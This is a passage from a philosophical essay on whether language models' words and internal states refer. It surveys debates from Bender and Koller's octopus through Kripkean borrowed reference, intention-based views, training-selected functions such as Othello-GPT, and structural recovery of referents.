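Even the fixed referents of numerals depend on this outside relation. A W3C document describes the whole numbers as a data type, and programmers write software that follows it. No such document specifies what "Arden" refers to in the two databases. The town hall's staff use the name for the municipality and the transport authority's staff use it for the metropolitan area, and they may not discover the difference until the Grand Hotel disputes a tax bill.

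## Do the words of a language model refer?

A language model's training text may include pages about Arden from both the town hall and the transport authority. If a visitor asks the model whether the Grand Hotel pays the hotel tax, the answer will contain the word "Arden". When the town hall's staff write that word, it refers to their municipality. Philosophers disagree about whether it refers to anything when a model produces it.

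It is easy to confuse three questions here:

- Do the words in the model's output refer to anything?
- Does the model itself refer to things, as a speaker does?
- Do the model's internal states refer to anything outside the model?

The answers can differ. A photocopy of the town hall's leaflet contains words that refer to Arden, but neither the photocopier nor its internal states refer to anything. When Cal mistook Bob for Ann, the name he used referred to Ann, but Cal was referring to Bob. A frog has no words, but a signal from its retina may still be about a fly.

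### An octopus on the telegraph line

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller began the current debate in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. The models they discussed learned from form alone, and they argued that no system could learn meaning that way.

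*The Vector Grounding Problem* gives a version of Bender and Koller's thought experiment in which two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Because the octopus has only ever encountered the signals, its word "coconut" seems to mean only what the castaways read into it.

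Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually fail. If a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, it would be unable to give a suitable answer, because it had never perceived the objects involved. Language models often give plausible answers to questions like this, so Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the castaways might never notice the switch. This makes the example stronger, because the argument no longer depends on the octopus making a mistake.

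Even if the example shows that the octopus cannot learn what "coconut" refers to, the word may still refer to something when the octopus uses it, because people often use words to refer to things they could not identify.

### Borrowed names

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare two cases. At a picnic, ants crawling through the sand happen to leave a trail in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, your friend Luke texts you the same sentence. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

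Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read an article consisting of that one sentence. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, and he could not tell the two men apart. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he picked it up from a community whose use of it leads back to Peano, as in Kripke's account of names.

A language model that learned from the same article might produce the same sentence. Neither the model nor Luke has any experience of Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the words in the model's training text already had a history of use, so the text was never just form. That history can connect the word "Peano" to Peano even if the model has no access to it, just as it does for Luke, who is wrong about who the name refers to.

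Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether the model's word refers depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name, and they do not claim to have proved that the word does refer. They end with the story of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. Over time he becomes fluent and, like the model, writes that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Most people would accept that he is referring to Peano. The story is good evidence that a speaker can refer without senses that reach the outside world. But Izzy also writes "Get me out of here!", which shows that he has wishes of his own, and a sceptic could think that these wishes separate him from a model.

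According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026), Koch (2025) argues that texts by language models meet Kripke's conditions for reference, at least for proper names and some other terms, because the models inherit reference from their training data.

One of Kripke's conditions may be hard for a model to meet. He thought that people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If you hear about Napoleon and give his name to your pet aardvark, you do not have this intention, and your use of the name does not refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention cannot be very sophisticated, because children use names successfully before they can think about reference. At most, a speaker needs an implicit intention to go along with the community. They leave open whether models can have such an intention.

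### Is history enough?

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history alone cannot give it a referent. He takes up Putnam's Twin Earth example, which Mandelkern and Linzen had used. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a chemical called XYZ instead of H2O. Before anybody knew any chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

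Mandelkern and Linzen argue that our word "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ because H2O played a part in the word's history and XYZ did not. Ostertag points out that oxygen played a part too, because every sample of H2O contains oxygen. The history therefore explains why "water" doesn't refer to XYZ, but not why it refers to H2O rather than oxygen.

Ordinary speakers may defer to chemists, who do not call pure oxygen "water", but chemists themselves use the word in different ways. They use it loosely when they ask for something to drink. In the laboratory, a chemist will accept a normal mixture of isotopes for a warm water bath but not for a sensitive experiment on isotopes. Ostertag thinks we cannot say which of these uses counts without appealing again to what speakers believe or intend.

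This is the qua problem again, which also left open whether the robot's symbol Q referred to cats or pets. People face it as much as models do, and something must solve it for them if their words refer to water and not to oxygen. Whatever solves the problem does so before the word reaches a model. So Ostertag gives a good reason to think that history alone does not create reference, though it might still pass on reference that a word already has.

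His other objection is that reference passes along Kripke's chain only if speakers have the right intentions. He accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have these intentions, or if speakers do not need them, but he doubts that either is true.

### Which bat?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words need intentions to have meaning and that models have none. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to mean that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat her word refers to, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

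Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that without an intention, the word "bat" would not refer to either kind of bat. They extend the argument to unambiguous words, because any string of letters could have had a different meaning in another language. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain, and a speaker's intention determines which variety of English they are speaking.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed that a name used by a system can refer without the system having intentions. On their view, it can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information the system received with the name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if a famous boxer is the main source of a model's information about the name, the model would be referring to the boxer when it told a customer called Muhammad his credit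 score. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the customer's own records, which the model received during the conversation, are a better guide to the referent. But they would then need a rule for when information from the conversation outweighs information from training.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that speakers can have implicit intentions without thinking about them. They define an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker does. For example, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and her concept of the animal led her to say "bat".

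They give several reasons to think that models have nothing like this. A model first breaks text into tokens, which are often fragments of words with no meaning of their own. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and "bat" gets the same vector whichever bat the writer meant. Similar networks can learn from brain scans or protein data, so nothing about the vectors marks them as representing words. Finally, training teaches the model only to predict tokens.

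The point about "bat" is true only of the model's initial vector for the word. The model uses that vector and the context to calculate later ones, which will generally be different after "The cricketer picked up a" than after "In the cave hung a". A model could therefore have internal states that function like Sita's two concepts. The point about tokens is not decisive either, since people also read by recognising letters that mean nothing on their own. If an implicit intention is a connection between a representation and an output, we can't rule out that a model has intentions until we know whether its internal states represent anything.

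Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain why models' answers seem meaningful. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and a model answers that a bat can, you assume that "bat" refers to the animal, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and false. You give the answer what they call ersatz meaning by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it, and you often learn something true as a result.

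One difficulty for their view is that a photocopier has no intentions, but a photocopy of a book is meaningful. They reply that the copy preserves the meaning of the original, whereas a model produces new text. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think the comparison still works for single words, which the model copies from its training data and combines in new ways. This seems right for an unusual name like "Peano". It is less convincing for "bat", because the training data contains both uses of the word and something has to determine which one the model has copied.

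### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version published in February 2026) that some internal states of language models refer to things in the world. On their account, a state that refers to something must carry information about it, and training must have favoured the state for that reason.

They think language models easily meet the requirement about information. People write about the world they live in, so patterns in their text carry information about it. A model gets this information only through people, but most of us also know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, and our thoughts are still about uranium.

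The requirement about training is harder to meet. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Success depends on what the text contains, whether or not it is true. But companies then train their chatbots further on human preferences. In a simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one, and the training makes answers like the chosen one more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this favours internal states that carry information about the world, because such states help the model give true answers. If a state of this kind leads to a false answer, it has failed to perform its function, however plausible the answer sounds.

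Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a minor stage of training determined whether a model had meaning, since models are already impressive after pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive output and meaning are separate. Many simple organisms have internal states that are about something, and a system could produce impressive text without any such states. This is a good answer to Grindrod, but a more serious problem is that the judges can reward only what they believe to be accurate. If most judges thought that Peano had proved arithmetic incomplete, training would favour states that led the model to say so. The function of those states might then be to track what judges accept rather than what is true. The problem is smaller when the judges check an answer against something besides their own beliefs, for example by running code the model has written.

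Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more cautiously that pre-training alone may sometimes be enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that its internal states recorded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held one of the opponent's. When they altered a state so that it recorded an opponent's piece as the player's own, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The network was therefore using this record to predict moves. Keeping such a record is more efficient than memorising games, because many different sequences of moves lead to the same position.

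Othello may be the easiest possible case, however, because a game depends only on its pattern of positions and moves, as Haugeland's example of solitaire with dominoes showed. Anything with the right pattern counts as an Othello board, so a network that tracks the pattern is tracking the game. But a network could track a pattern that fits cats without its states being about cats, since other things might fit the same pattern. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect the argument from pre-training to work only in limited areas.

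Their account also makes reference depend on a model's past. If an untrained model's randomly chosen settings happened to match those of a trained chatbot exactly, it would give the same answers. But Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states would not refer to anything, because training had not selected them. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds this kind of result hard to accept. He imagines a model so good after pre-training that further training changes nothing. If only chatbots can refer, the model would refer after this training but not before, even though it had not changed. He adds that people constantly copy models, so whether a copy referred could depend on when somebody made it.

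Identical things can differ because of their history. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, and "water" refers to different liquids on Earth and Twin Earth. Copies of a trained model also pose little difficulty, since training explains their settings just as it explains the original's. Søgaard's example of further training that changes nothing is harder to answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that training gives states their function by explaining why the model has them, but the further training in this example explains none of them.

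### Meaning without reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that models can have meaning without any link between words and things. They noted that many meaningful words have no obvious referent. They favour a theory in which a word's meaning depends on the role its concept plays in a person's reasoning. On this theory, a model that learns how words relate to one another could capture much of their meaning.

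The theory is most plausible for words like "and". To know what "and" means, it may be enough to know that you can infer "A and B" from A and B together, and infer each of them from "A and B". If a model's output follows these rules, on this theory its "and" means what ours does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that electrical circuits can have the same structure. An AND-gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, but nobody thinks the gate means "and".

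We can strengthen their reply by asking what 1 stands for. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the gate's output is true only when both inputs are true, so it matches "and". If 1 stands for false and 0 for true, the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same gate matches "or". A defender of Piantadosi and Hill can answer that inference runs from premises to a conclusion, and that this direction separates "and" from "or". But we would still have to explain what makes a model's step from one string to another an inference.

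A word's role in reasoning may determine what "and" means, but it does not determine whom "Peano" refers to, because the name's role in Luke's reasoning fits Gödel better than Peano. Newman's objection also applies to any theory that describes only how words relate to one another.

Reto Gubelmann, in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), rejects the symbol grounding problem instead of trying to solve it. He traces it to the theory that the mind is a computer working on inner symbols. He argues that it arises for natural language only if we adopt a questionable theory of meaning, and that we have no good reason to apply either theory to language models. If meaning depends on norms for using words, we can ask whether a model follows the norms without first looking for a link between its symbols and things. This may remove the need for a general theory of such links, but the norms for a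 place name still concern a particular place. The town hall and the transport authority, for example, follow different norms for "Arden", and to describe the difference we have to mention the municipality and the metropolitan area.

### Recovering referents from the pattern of a text

The permutation proof shows only that the words in a text have other possible interpretations. Some of these may be so complicated that we can reasonably ignore them, so the proof doesn't establish that nobody could work out what the words refer to just from their pattern.

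Suppose archaeologists dig up tablets in a lost script. The tablets have six entries, each with two words joined by the same sign, and use six different words in all. The archaeologists also have a map of six ancient towns with six roads between them. They guess that the words are the towns' names and that the sign means "has a road to". There are 720 ways to match six names with six towns.

If the roads and the entries each form a ring, 12 of these ways make every entry true, because we can start at any of the six towns and go round in either direction. We cannot tell from the pattern alone which of the 12 is right.

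Suppose the six roads are arranged less symmetrically. Four of them link A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, and the other two link F to B and to C. If the entries have the same pattern, only one way of matching the names to the towns makes them all true. A and E are the only towns with a single road. A's road leads to a town with three roads and E's to a town with two, so we can tell A from E, and this also identifies their neighbours B and D. Of the two towns left, C has three roads and F has two.

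The permutation proof still applies. We can swap the names of A and F and keep every entry true by changing what the sign means. But instead of "has a road to", the sign must then mean something like "would have a road to, if A and F changed places". In the ring, we can move every name one town along and the sign can keep its simple meaning. The pattern can therefore single out the referents if it is lopsided enough and we accept only simple meanings, much as Lewis preferred natural properties.

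The archaeologists might have guessed wrongly about the sign, which could record marriages between ruling families instead of roads. There are 15 possible links between six towns, and 5,005 ways to choose six of those links. About 14 per cent of these, or 720, have the lopsided pattern. If the archaeologists tried ten relations that had nothing to do with the tablets, each with six randomly placed links, they should expect one or two to fit by accident. But with 20 towns and 30 links, the chance of an accidental fit would be less than one in a quadrillion. A large collection of text contains far more structure, so it could rule out far more wrong guesses.

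Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case that seems to exclude any such recovery. They imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on the same text would learn the same settings whether the text was in English or English*. They are right about this, but if people mostly write what they believe to be true, it would be a strange coincidence for speakers of English* to produce the same text as English speakers while writing about different things. Either their words would need contrived meanings, like the sign after the swap, or their world would have to share the pattern of ours.

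Requiring meanings to be simple excludes the contrived ones, but not those drawn from another world with the same pattern. People on Twin Earth could write exactly what we write about water, and their word would have as simple a meaning as ours, so no one could tell from the text alone which planet it came from. The archaeologists avoid this problem because they already know which part of the world their map shows.

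### Matching one model to another

Researchers have used a similar method on real models. A model places words used in similar contexts near each other in a space with many dimensions. If two models arrange their words in similar patterns, we can try to line up the two spaces without a dictionary. In a tiny example, an English model puts "dog" close to "wolf" and both far from "spoon". If a German model puts two words close together and a third far away, the third is probably the word for "spoon".

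Søgaard reports that such patterns are similar enough across languages for researchers to extract bilingual dictionaries from text without any translated examples. Researchers have also found similar patterns in models of text and models of images, and Jha and colleagues (2025) found them in language models with different architectures. Søgaard argues that such similarities would not be possible if models had learned only grammar and the inferential links between words, so the models must have learned something about reference as well.

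This conclusion does not follow from the dictionaries. If speakers of English and German connect their words in similar ways, those links may be enough to match the words of one language to the words of the other. A translation connects words only to other words, which was Lewis's objection to Markerese.

Matching a language model's vectors with those of an image model brings them closer to the world, but it still only pairs one set of vectors with another. It doesn't settle whether the vector for a picture of a dog is about dogs, a question that is hard to answer, as the example of the robot that fed cats illustrates. Søgaard allows for this by distinguishing weak referential semantics, which relates words to some representation of the world, from strong referential semantics, which relates them to the world itself. He claims evidence only for the weak kind.

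Recovering a word's referent is also different from giving the word one. The names on the tablets referred to towns long before archaeologists worked out which name belonged to which town. If someone could recover the referents of English words from a model's vectors, this would show that the model had kept a great deal of information about how people use those words, but it would not by itself make the model's own words refer.

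### Mapping the disagreement

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions and adds a sixth of his own, which combines two of the others.

| Position | Do words have meaning through links to other words? | Do words refer? |
|---|---|---|
| Form only | No | No |
| Meaning without reference | Yes | No |
| Reference through structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure resembles other representations of the world |
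| Reference through history | Yes | Yes, because the words come from people who use them to refer |
| Reference through feedback | Yes | Only in chatbots that learn from human feedback |
| Structure and history | Yes | Yes, for both reasons |

He places Bender and Koller in the first row, Piantadosi and Hill in the second, and Mandelkern and Linzen in the fourth. He thinks the first two rows differ mostly in how they use the word "syntax". Models cannot store most of their training text, so they must guess missing words in some other way. They also do well on tests of synonyms and of what a sentence entails. People who disagree about whether to call this ability syntax or meaning may still agree about what the models can do.

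Søgaard puts Coelho Mollo and Millière in the fifth row based on an earlier version of their paper. In their later argument about Othello-GPT, they attribute some reference to models without human feedback, so they no longer fit neatly in that row.

Søgaard suggests that structure is a natural explanation of how words like colour terms refer, and history of how proper names do. This fits the examples well. The similarities between colours form a lopsided pattern that a model could learn, whereas Luke's information about Peano would lead us to the wrong man. But the structure around a word can point to one thing and its history to another, and then we need to know which takes priority.

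The positions also answer different questions from our original three. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss the words in a model's output and leave aside whether the model refers to things as a speaker does. Coelho Mollo and Millière start from the model's internal states and think the output gets its meaning from the states that cause it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the words mean anything because they deny that the model has a speaker's intentions. Someone could accept that a model's "Peano" refers to Peano in the way a photocopied name does and still deny that the model itself refers to anybody.

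Rhee thinks the debate relies too much on the idea that reference links one word to one thing. In conversation, we judge what other people are referring to by how they use a word, draw distinctions, accept corrections and carry on with the topic. Rhee calls the pattern of descriptions, memories, inferences and uses associated with an expression its referential profile. A model has no memories of Paris, but its training turns patterns in what people have written about Paris into numerical relations that help it distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference, which depends on human language and differs from human reference.

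Unlike a chain of past uses alone, profiles help explain how a model uses an ambiguous name consistently. They are less suited to explaining what makes the name refer to a particular thing, because a profile can be wrong. For example, Luke's profile of Peano consists almost entirely of something Gödel did. Rhee accepts that a chain of past uses may connect the name to its referent, so the two accounts are compatible.

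### Models that learn from images and actions

Many newer models learn from more than text, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that training on images does not automatically make a model's states refer. CLIP, for example, is trained to match captions with pictures, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives its states the function of tracking anything beyond those matches.

They say the same about giving a language model a robot body. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the model's states have the same functions as before it was connected to the robot.

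The case is different when training combines seeing, acting and succeeding. In a later summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, a robot's body positions and records of its movements. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot change the world in a particular way.

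Learning from physical success avoids some of the trouble with human judges. If a robot learning to pick up cups closes its hand on empty air, it has failed, whatever anyone believes. But the qua problem remains, because the state that guided its hand might refer to cups or to anything shaped like one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask what has the content when a language model is part of a larger system. Suppose an agent built on a language model answers the visitor's question about the hotel tax by looking up the town hall's page, storing the definition of Arden in a separate memory and checking the hotel's address against it. The language model might produce the same word "Arden" without doing any of this. They suggest that different parts of such a system may get their content in different ways, so we may have to say whether we are asking about the language model, the memory or the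 whole agent.
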